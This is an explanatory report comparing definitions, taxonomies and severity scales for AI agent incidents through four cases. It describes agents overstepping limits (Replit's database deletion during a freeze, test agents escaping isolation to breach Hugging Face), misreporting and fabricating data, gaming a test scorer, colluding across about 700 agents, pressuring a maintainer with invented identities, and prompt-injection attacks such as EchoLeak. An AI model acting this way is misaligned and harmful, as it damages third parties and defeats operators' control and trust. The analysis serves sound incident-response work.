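# Common categories and severity scales for AI agent failures

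## AI agents, incidents and four test cases

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, data and permissions that someone has given it. As The Indian Express explained in its coverage of recent failures, an agent can open email, browse the web, write code and operate other software with little human intervention between actions. A chatbot, by contrast, stops after it returns an answer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) adopts a European Union description of such systems as working towards goals rather than isolated tasks. While a task may take one exchange, a goal usually takes many steps, most of which the agent chooses.

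AI agents have deleted a company's database and broken into the systems of a firm unrelated to their work. Researchers have shown that a stranger's email can make an AI office assistant leak data. Developers, regulators and the people who maintain incident databases describe such events in different terms and grade them on different scales, or not at all. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes three imaginary organisations that experience similar events. One reports a safety anomaly, another a cyber incident, and the third a research artifact. A policymaker reading all three reports could not tell whether they described the same kind of event.

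### Why an agent's failure is hard to describe

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the question and answer contain nearly everything needed to understand the failure. An agent's failure involves a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and effects on other systems, and the step that causes the damage may come long after the original error.

Suppose an office asks an agent to delete old entries from a customer list. The agent reads a note in a shared folder, stores a summary of it, and an hour later relies on that summary to delete current customers' records. The model may have misread the note, or the note may have been wrong or planted by an outsider. The database also accepted a mass deletion without asking for confirmation, and somebody had given the agent permission to delete. Several of these causes can apply to one event, and an investigator would look in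 a different place for each. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent events, therefore treats agent failures as system failures, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access, untrusted content and delegated authority.

Different companies often supply these pieces. One trains the model, another runs the platform (the product or service on which people build or run agents), a third provides a tool, and the customer sets the permissions. Each may hold only part of the logs, and each has an interest in how the others describe the event. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, told The Indian Express that companies describe their systems as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, but as mere tools that an operator misused when it is mundane. If she is right, choosing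 a category for a failure also implies who is responsible for it.

Agents also combine tools, sub-agents and outside data while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during development or testing. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, a full description of an incident can include the agent's permissions, memory state, tool versions, exchanged messages and execution logs. Some of these records may come from parts that ran in parallel with unsynchronized clocks. The researchers caution that none of these features is strictly unique to agents, only much more pronounced in them. It is therefore still an open question whether agents need their own scheme or additions to the existing schemes for AI and for software in general.

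### The parts of a shared scheme

A scheme for comparing such events needs four parts:

- A definition of an incident, which settles which events go into the record at all, and therefore what any total means.
- A set of categories, or taxonomy, with rules for placing a case in them. Someone who finds one failure can then look up others that came about in the same way.
- A severity scale, which puts events in order of seriousness. A safety team can use it to decide what to deal with first, and a regulator can use it to set the level above which firms must report.
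- A reporting format, which lists the facts that a report must contain and the form in which to give them.

The other parts depend on the reporting format. A reviewer cannot grade the loss of a database if the report omits whether the owner got the data back, or sort an event by its cause if the report omits the agent's instructions. Agreement on one part also does not ensure agreement on the others. Two incident databases could use identical categories and still produce totals that cannot be compared, because one includes only events that caused harm and the other also includes close calls.

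The terms incident, hazard, near miss and vulnerability have different meanings. An incident is a recorded or reportable event involving an AI system; definitions differ on whether harm must have occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses hazard to mean an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident but has not caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm, or become an incident, but did not. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In computer security, known vulnerabilities often receive a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number so that everyone can refer to the same one.

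Kumar and colleagues make a distinction in their catalogue that applies to all of these, between realised harm, which a real party suffered, and harm that someone has only shown to be possible.

### Case 1: Replit's coding agent, July 2025

Replit's AI agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out the agent. Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. No attacker was involved, and the deletion happened during a declared freeze, when nothing in the live system was supposed to change.

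Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). He also announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their live code.

Lemkin did lose data, but the best evidence suggests the loss was temporary. The agent's output stated that restoring the earlier version would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself, and SaaStr later referred to "our eventual successful data recovery". The public records are less clear. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* includes "Loss of Production Data", which is accurate but omits the recovery. The AI-generated text of the OECD incident monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding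 Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes "permanent data loss", which is wrong if Lemkin's account is right.

Much of the rest of the story, including the often-repeated line that the agent had "panicked", comes from text the agent produced when Lemkin questioned it. That text is not a log, and the agent's output had already been wrong about the recovery, so there is little reason to rely on it for the cause. Similar caution applies to the OECD entry's statement that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error, because evidence that it fabricated data would not show why it did so.

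### Case 2: EchoLeak, June 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a user's mail and documents to answer requests. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that an attacker could use an email to make Copilot send data out of the user's account, a flaw named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Kumar and colleagues note that the recipient did not have to click on anything, although Copilot retrieved the email only while handling a request from the user.

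This attack is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider with no direct control over an agent influences it by placing instructions in material it will read. Unlike the Replit case, this one involves an attacker, but in the documented events researchers played that role.

Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to any customer, even though the paper they cite for the flaw has "real-world exploit" in its title. The exploit was feasible against a real product, but that does not mean anybody lost data. Customers may still have been harmed without anyone documenting it, particularly because a victim might never notice a leak.

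### Case 3: OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an intruder had entered part of its production infrastructure and that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire intrusion. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know whose agents they were or which model powered them. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and disclosed it the next day.

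In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI said it had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test environment was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet, and certain safeguards were off so that the results would reflect the models' full capabilities. The agents reached the internet anyway, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems without any person directing them to. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release drove most of the activity. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the customer version, also took part.

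OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset server workers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and limited internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data into public datasets. One agent altered a private source repository, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. On July 16 it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

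Agents also used a customer's account at a service that OpenAI calls only Organization 1, and they took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. Modal says its own platform stayed secure. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or the availability of its products.

A second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), comes from outsiders whom OpenAI allowed on its premises for six days. They worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

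The accounts differ somewhat on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information on how the test's automatic scorer worked, not for the answer keys. The two accounts are closer than they look, since OpenAI also describes agents that had held the right answer for days and carried on because of what they had read about the scorer.

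The independent account also has limits. OpenAI paid nothing for it beyond providing free use of its models, but AI agents described in the account as "often-unreliable" did much of the analysis, and checking OpenAI's own report was outside the account's scope.

It is also unclear where the case begins and ends. OpenAI traces the first unsanctioned messages between agents, and the first unintended internet access, to training runs in May. On July 4, heavy agent activity brought down an internal OpenAI service. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and activity on OpenAI's own systems set off the alert that exposed the case. OpenAI treats the actions against its own infrastructure as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face.

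### Case 4: the UK AI Security Institute's tests, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it set agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times, with seven models. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were off, as is common in such tests. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access, so any use of it was not an escape from a closed environment.

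AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, reports that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI used in 35 runs, took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious sequence, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. It then used invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, to real people, and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. One left public notes and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI staff stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert on July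 28, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

AISI has identified no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had "a limited real-world effect" in contained circumstances. It also acknowledges that in several instances harm was narrowly avoided, through somebody's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

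Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this is not a failure rate for products on sale, because the test conditions were deliberately permissive. In a number of runs, an error in the task prompt also implied that no solution existed within the permitted scope, although some agents overstepped even when the prompt was sound. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they do not count as 19 separate incidents. AISI cannot yet say how far that agent's reasoning treated the targets as real or as part of a fictional test.

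## What counts as an incident, and as one incident

AISI called its August publication an incident report, although it had identified no resulting real-world harm. The OECD defines incidents by their consequences, so under its definition the events in that report are a hazard. Under a definition that three US agencies published in October 2026, they are an incident whether or not anyone was harmed, because an agent went beyond the limits its operator set.

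### Definitions based on harm or danger

The OECD's definition came out of more than 18 months of discussion among experts and government officials. In the OECD's article *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
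- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Under the OECD definition, an event is an AI incident only if it leads to harm. If harm could have happened but didn't, the event is a hazard. The definition is otherwise broad. The harm may be indirect, and because the definition covers the use of AI systems, a person who does damage with a system that works correctly has also caused an AI incident. The OECD lets governments decide which incidents and hazards to address, so two countries could adopt its wording and still collect different events.

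The AI Incident Database also records near harm. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as requiring companies to report "serious incidents" involving AI systems in high-risk environments such as critical infrastructure. The duty to report therefore depends on the setting as well as the harm. A coding agent that deletes a business's contact data may do real damage outside such an environment.

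Under US law, an event can be a cybersecurity incident without causing harm. The statutory definition, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses, covers any event that, without legal authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" data or a computer system, whether the danger is exposure, alteration or loss of access. It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violations, of law, security policies or acceptable use policies.

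*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposes working definitions for two categories of AI incident. An "AI cybersecurity incident" is an attack on an AI system that at least endangers the system or its data. An "AI-induced incident" is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has caused harm. Oddly, these definitions can count an unsuccessful attack on an agent as an incident, but not a malfunction that causes no harm.

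### The US definition of a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident". NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use instead of AI. President Trump ordered the change on September 29, 2026, for official communications and other non-statutory documents. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the order gives SI the existing legal meaning of artificial intelligence. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, including quite ordinary software. "Superintelligence" normally refers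 to a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every domain, and the US documents don't claim that such a machine exists. The order also called for a proposed legal definition within 60 days, so the official meaning may change.

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these limits, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it "may or may not affect an external party". An event can count as an incident without causing harm, though harm affects its severity.

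A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". It comes at an earlier point than the OECD's hazard. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment and does no damage. The OECD would classify this as at most a hazard, but the US agencies would already count it as an incident. Their near miss would be something like an agent that finds an open route to the internet but is stopped by a monitor before using it.

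Most of the difficulty lies in the word "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. In a footnote, the agencies say they count an action as instructed if it results from a malicious prompt injection or from an intentional backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that somebody built into the model. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review summarise the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

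Other words in the definition also require judgement. The agencies give no threshold for "significant" and list severity scores as future work. Including "implicit" limits, which nobody wrote down, prevents a developer from excusing an agent because no rule specifically prohibited what it did, but reviewers may disagree afterwards about what the operator meant.

### The four cases under these definitions

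The answers below are readings of the wording, not official rulings.

| Case | OECD | US cybersecurity incident | NIST working categories, May 2026 | US control incident, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a database | Incident, if a temporary loss of data is harm to property | Probably, because data became unavailable | AI-induced, if the temporary loss is harm | Yes |
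| EchoLeak | Hazard | An attack would count; the researchers' demonstration probably doesn't | AI cybersecurity incident, if an attacker uses the flaw | No, because prompt injection counts as an instruction |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Incident, most likely | Yes | AI-induced | Yes |
| AISI's tests | Hazard | Probably, because of the malicious code | Not clearly either one | Yes |

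Only the Hugging Face case counts under all four with little argument. The OECD's list does not mention intrusions as such, so a reviewer would still have to treat the compromised servers and exposed data as harm to property, or the downloading of private code as a breach of intellectual property obligations. Either reading seems reasonable.

In the Replit case, Lemkin recovered the data, so it is unclear whether the harm lasted long enough to count. *Name it to tame it* includes reversibility among its dimensions of harm, but the definition sets no minimum duration. A temporary loss can therefore qualify if the reviewer accepts that data are property.

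The control definition fits the Replit case more easily. The freeze was an explicit limit, and there is no evidence that anyone told the agent to delete the database. But the agencies don't define "operator". It could mean Replit, which supplied the agent, or Lemkin, who was using it. This matters because an agent could respect a customer's limits while breaking the platform's, or the reverse.

EchoLeak falls outside the control definition because the attacker's email is an adversarial source, so whatever Copilot does in response is instructed. It isn't a control near miss either, because a near miss has to risk becoming a control incident, and a successful EchoLeak attack would not have been one. The footnote excludes only events whose "primary cause" is prompt injection, so an agent that went well beyond the instructions in a malicious email might still qualify.

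AISI's tests come close to fitting neither of NIST's two categories from May, because nobody was attacking the agents and AISI knows of no harm that they caused. The control definition applies because the agents acted against real people and organisations outside their task. AISI had given them internet access, but that did not authorise every use of it.

### Whether harm must have occurred

The argument for requiring harm starts from the idea that a public record should show what AI systems have done to people. Outsiders can often check whether harm occurred, but whether an error could have caused harm is a judgement. Almost any error could hurt somebody in some circumstances, so a record of possible harms has no obvious limit. The OECD partly accepts this reasoning and gives potential harm a separate name.

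The argument against defining incidents by harm is that harm often depends on something other than the AI system. In AISI's tests, a maintainer refused to approve an agent's malicious code. If the maintainer had accepted it and users had suffered damage, the agent's behaviour up to that point would have been the same, but the event would have counted as an incident instead of a hazard. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat could learn nearly as much from the failed attempt.

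Harm is also hard to check. A company whose data leaked through EchoLeak might never find out. The loss in the Replit case looked permanent at first, but it wasn't. A label based on harm can therefore change months later if someone discovers a victim or recovers a backup.

A label based on control is more stable in this respect, because it depends on what the agent did and what its operator allowed. But outsiders rarely know either in full. On July 16, Hugging Face knew it had suffered a cybersecurity incident. It couldn't have known that this was also a control incident, because it didn't know whose agents had entered its systems or what instructions they had.

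Whether a record should include events that caused no harm depends on what the record is for. Measuring damage requires events in which harm occurred, and prevention also requires those that ended harmlessly. The OECD's separate labels for incidents and hazards can serve both purposes if somebody collects the hazards. The worry that possible harms have no limit is a good reason for a threshold, such as the US requirement of a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk, but it doesn't justify leaving out all possible harms.

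### Whether an event inside a test counts

Developers test for dangerous behaviour so that it appears where it can't hurt anyone. If every dangerous behaviour found in testing counted as an incident, the developer that tested most thoroughly would have the worst record and a reason to test less. California's SB 53 includes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in its definition of a "critical safety incident", and New York's RAISE Act adopts that definition.

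This reasoning assumes that the behaviour stays inside the test, which it didn't in either the Hugging Face or the AISI case. How much an exception for tests covers also depends on how broadly one describes the behaviour. OpenAI's ExploitGym test was designed to make agents exploit software, not break into an outside company. The exception might cover the Hugging Face attack if the behaviour is described as "hacking", but it wouldn't if the behaviour is described as "attacking companies outside the test".

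NIST, NSA and CISA instead include evaluations in their definition, which depends on whether the agent stayed within its task. An agent that hacks its assigned target is following its instructions, but it leaves its task if it goes on to attack a real company, even during a test. The definition also doesn't require anyone to establish whether the agent treated its targets as real, which AISI has so far been unable to do for its most active agent.

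An attack is still hard to classify when the model was told that its real target was simulated. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, describes tests of Anthropic's models on machines that were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The models' instructions said that they were in an offline simulation. If a model in that position attacks a real company because its instructions present the company as a simulated target, it has arguably done what its operator told it to do. On a strict reading, no control incident has occurred, even though a real company has suffered an intrusion.

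The agencies list "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" as an example of a control incident. A reviewer could therefore still count the case as one, because the operator never meant to authorise an attack on a real company. The definition supports either answer, and would be clearer if it said how to classify cases where the operator's instructions are themselves mistaken.

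### Whether attacks and departures belong under one word

The US agencies separate attacks on agents from agents' own departures by the AI system's role. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the event, while in a cybersecurity incident, an information system is the target. An event can be both, such as an agent breaking into someone's servers. A control incident can also have nothing to do with computer security, such as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery in ways it shouldn't.

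Separating attacks from departures makes sense because they have different causes and often need different remedies. A company might respond to prompt injection by restricting what outside material an agent can act on, while a departure from the task might require changes to the model's training. Mixing the two would also make it harder to see whether agents are becoming more reliable, since a wave of attacks could raise the incident total even if agents were departing from their instructions less often.

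But the people who first respond to an event may not know its cause. If an agent sends confidential files to a stranger, its owner has to contain the leak before finding out whether a malicious email was involved. If the definition of an incident depends on the cause, the owner can't tell in the meantime whether to open an incident report.

A single event can also include both uninstructed actions and actions instructed by an adversary. At the same NIST workshop, Nelson (2026) noted in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that an AI system can be the victim of an incident or deceive people on an attacker's behalf. In AISI's tests, agents tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to find. If another system had followed them, the first agent's action would have been uninstructed, but the second agent's might have counted as instructed by an adversarial source.

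The Hugging Face case raises a similar problem because the agents exchanged messages. If a message from another agent counts as direction from an adversarial source, many of those agents were acting on instructions. It makes more sense to judge the group as a whole, and the definition allows this because it covers "one or more" agents. The distinction between attacks and departures seems more useful as a category assigned after an investigation than as a condition for recording an event.

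### The affected third parties

In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive objects mainly that the US guidance leaves out the victims. By this account, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents during training or evaluation between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. The agents reached Hugging Face, the Medicare portal of the government agency Services Australia, and US State Department forms, among others. None of the outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time. The executive also objects that the definition excludes prompt injection, a serious concern for businesses that merely use agents.

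The first objection is only partly right about the definition, which clearly covers events that affect outsiders. The agencies also ask developers to open channels through which affected third parties can report incidents. According to the National Law Review, they ask developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if that party was not the final target. But an outsider still can't apply the definition without knowing the agent's instructions, which only the operator can provide. The objection about prompt injection is entirely right.

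CISA said the guidance was aimed at organisations working with highly capable agents, particularly "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", The Vanguard USA reported. Such agents can do unusual damage, and the organisation running them is best placed to stop them.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering covering the remaining events in a two-part update of its main incident-response guide, with one part on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The guidance on highly capable agents is a separate document. NIST seems to be dividing the topics between documents rather than treating prompt injection as less important.

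The plan sets no deadlines, however, and the narrow definition may spread before the rest arrives. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect it to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and court cases. For example, an insurance policy that covered only "control incidents" would not pay a customer whose agent leaked data because of a malicious email.

### One incident or many

People who agree that something was an incident may still count it differently. The Mitiga executive reports roughly 30 disclosed cases but puts the true number at over 80, based on a personal tally of developers' reports and documented instances. The article doesn't explain what counts as one case. Some of the difference may come from events the developers left out, and some from splitting one event into several.

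The Hugging Face case shows how much the count depends on the unit. It is one incident if we count attacks, about 700 if we count participating agents, and at least three if we count affected organisations, because the agents also reached customers of Organization 1 and Modal. The OECD's wording allows for "one or more AI systems" and a "series of events", and the US wording allows for one or more agents, so both permit treating the case as a single incident. Neither explains where a series begins or ends.

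OpenAI treats the actions against its internal systems as separate. Someone interested in causes might disagree, since OpenAI traces the unsanctioned messages back to May. Someone interested in damage might want a separate record for each victim. Both choices are sensible, but their totals can't be added together. A record could avoid some of this problem by describing one event and giving the numbers of agents, actions and affected parties separately. AISI did something similar when it reported the numbers of actions and runs separately.

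A flaw that exists in many deployments needs different treatment. EchoLeak has one CVE number no matter how many organisations use Copilot. If attackers had exploited it against 500 companies, an incident database might contain one entry or 500. Since nobody has documented a victim, a database that requires harm should have no entry for it. Counts of flaws, attacks and victims are all useful, but they measure different things. A malicious software package in the Mitiga executive's list of cases raises the same counting problem, because it reached a security company and 14 other systems.

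Harm can also come from several systems interacting, even if none of them malfunctions. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argued in January 2026 that the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 overlooks this because it assumes that a single system causes each incident through a single occurrence. They asked the Commission to state that unexpected behaviour can arise from a system's interaction with other AI systems. Their criticism concerns the draft, and the final guidance may not have the same gap.

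In Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and the market lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Both are cases of interaction, although they involve pricing and trading software rather than AI agents in the present sense.

Another of their examples is a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A state-linked group had Anthropic's model Claude carry out the attack in separate tasks that looked harmless, without telling it the full purpose. Many small steps added up to one serious event, so a rule that examines each occurrence by itself could miss it. The US control definition would exclude this attack for another reason, since people directed the agent throughout.

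The OECD's wording can cover both kinds of event, because it allows for several systems and for a series of events. Similar wording would address much of the criticism of the EU draft, but it wouldn't settle who has to report. If five companies' pricing systems together push up the price of fuel, a regulator might receive five reports of the same incident. It might also receive none, because each company can truthfully say its own system worked as designed.

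## What existing schemes sort agent failures by

People who agree that an event was an incident may still categorize it differently. The Replit database deletion is an example of a "rogue agent" in one list of security risks and of "insufficient control" in a study of how people and agents interact. Both labels can be right because the first describes what the agent did and the second describes what the user could do about it.

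Most of the many existing schemes sort agent failures by one of five things: their cause, the form they take, the attack or weakness involved, the breakdown between a person and an agent, or the harm. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes several schemes, including a taxonomy with 14 categories, a glossary for auditors, and shorter lists from companies and developers.

### Causes

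Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- System factors stay the same whatever the agent is doing. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its inputs and tools).
- Contextual factors belong to a particular use. They include the definition of the task, the agent's tools and the information it works with.
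- Cognitive errors are flaws in the agent's observation, understanding, decision-making or execution of actions.

"Cognitive" here refers to flaws that an investigator can see in an agent's outputs or behaviour, and doesn't imply that agents think like people. Suppose a coding agent has to add payments to a website. It makes an observation error if it overlooks existing code, and an understanding error if it misses that subscriptions need recurring charges. It makes a decision-making error if it builds its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, and an execution error if it leaves out error handling.

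System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come just before the incident, so one event can have causes in every group. Ezell and colleagues find all three in EchoLeak. Copilot's scaffolding didn't filter out the malicious input or block the harmful output, and the attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read. Copilot may then have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway, but public information doesn't show which.

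The groups also overlap. For example, a reward function, which scores an agent's behaviour during training, is part of the system but also encodes a goal from the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category points to a useful fix, or both. This makes the framework better for investigating one incident than for counting many.

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed the GMF (goals, methods and failures) scheme for outsiders who have only news reports to work from. An annotator starts with what the AI system was for, such as translation, because reports nearly always mention it. The annotator then infers the likely technology from expert knowledge and from what systems in earlier incidents with the same goal used. Finally, the annotator infers technical causes, such as "distributional bias"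 or "concept drift", in the same way. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential".

In the first 41 incidents, annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident and marked just over half of all labels as "potential". The method is reasonable when nothing better is available, and the "potential" labels make the uncertainty clear. But a guess about one incident can become evidence for the next, so an early mistake may spread. The causes are also quite general. For example, annotators attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to distributional bias. Ezell and colleagues point out that inside information could show something more specific, such as whether the developer's instructions to human raters had biased the training.

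MIT's causal taxonomy, described in *The AI risk repository* (2024), is much simpler. It classifies risks by entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). Its developers started from an existing taxonomy and revised it to fit risks they had collected from earlier publications. They could classify 1,480 of 1,725 potential risks, or 86%. Another 136 lacked the necessary information, and 87 did not describe a risk.

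This taxonomy clearly separates the Replit and EchoLeak cases. An EchoLeak attack would be classified as human, intentional and post-deployment, while the Replit deletion was probably AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The Hugging Face case is harder to classify because it was pre-deployment for one of the models involved, an unreleased research model, and post-deployment for the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, which already had customers.

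### Failure modes

A failure mode is a recognisable way of going wrong, which may have different causes in different cases. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) for teams of agents that work together. They studied seven popular frameworks for building such teams, on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. They derived the categories from 150 traces, or records of the agents' work, using grounded theory, a method in which researchers read the cases first and form categories from what they find. The result was 14 modes in three groups:

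- System design issues: disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, and not recognising when to stop.
- Inter-agent misalignment: resetting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting in a way that doesn't match the reasoning.
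- Task verification: stopping too early, checking the result incompletely or not at all, and checking it incorrectly.

Cemri and colleagues use "failure" to mean that the agents did not achieve the task's objective. This definition suits engineers who want agents to finish their work, but it fits incidents poorly because an agent can finish its task and still do damage. The Hugging Face agents caused trouble partly by cooperating when each was supposed to work alone, but MAST's second group covers only teams that cooperate badly.

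A run can show a failure mode and still succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that carry out investigations, reports the failure mode of incorrect verification in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs and 50% of its successful ones.

Microsoft's taxonomy covers agents more broadly. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes how the company's AI red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, compiled the first version. The team catalogued failures from its own tests, had other Microsoft groups check the list, and interviewed practitioners outside the company.

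Microsoft's taxonomy separates security failures, which involve a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity in the agentic system, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. It also separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones that become more likely or more serious in agents. For example, bias and hallucination are existing failures, and a failure in communication between agents is a novel one.

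After a year of testing, the red team added seven modes, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) defines roughly as follows:

- Agentic supply chain compromise: a third-party component, such as a plugin, brings in plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- Goal hijacking: hostile instructions that look like part of the legitimate task redirect the agent's final goal, without fully compromising the agent.
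- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent gains privileges by claiming a false identity or permissions that nobody checks.
- Visual attack on a computer-use agent: something on the screen that looks harmless to a person contains instructions for the agent.
- Session context contamination: an attacker introduces information early in a session that biases later steps.
- MCP and plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, or a similar protocol.
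- Capability or architecture disclosure: the agent reveals details of its tools, instructions or safeguards.

Nearly all of these involve an attacker. This may be because the evidence came from a red team, whose job is to attack systems and which is less likely to come across an agent that deletes a database during ordinary work. The Replit case is also hard to classify as either a safety or a security failure. The deletion made the database unavailable, which suggests a security failure, but it also harmed a user, which suggests a safety failure.

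### Attacks and weaknesses

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of major security risks for software developers. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced one for agents in December 2025, which hundreds of experts had helped to write. The ten entries are:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
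4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

Memory poisoning is an attack, insecure communication is a weakness, and a cascading failure is a way damage spreads, so a single event could easily involve all three. An attacker might exploit insecure communication to poison one agent's memory, and the error might then spread to other agents. This overlap becomes a problem if someone uses the list to count incidents, but it isn't a serious fault in a list meant to tell developers what to protect against.

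Sotiropoulos and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example of agent goal hijack and Replit's agent as an example of a rogue agent. The second example is questionable because they associate rogue agents with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and the evidence for concealment is weak. Summaries by security companies fit the Replit case even less well. Auth0 describes rogue agents as "compromised", and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes them as "compromised or malicious". Nobody had compromised Replit's agent, and there is no good evidence that it was malicious.

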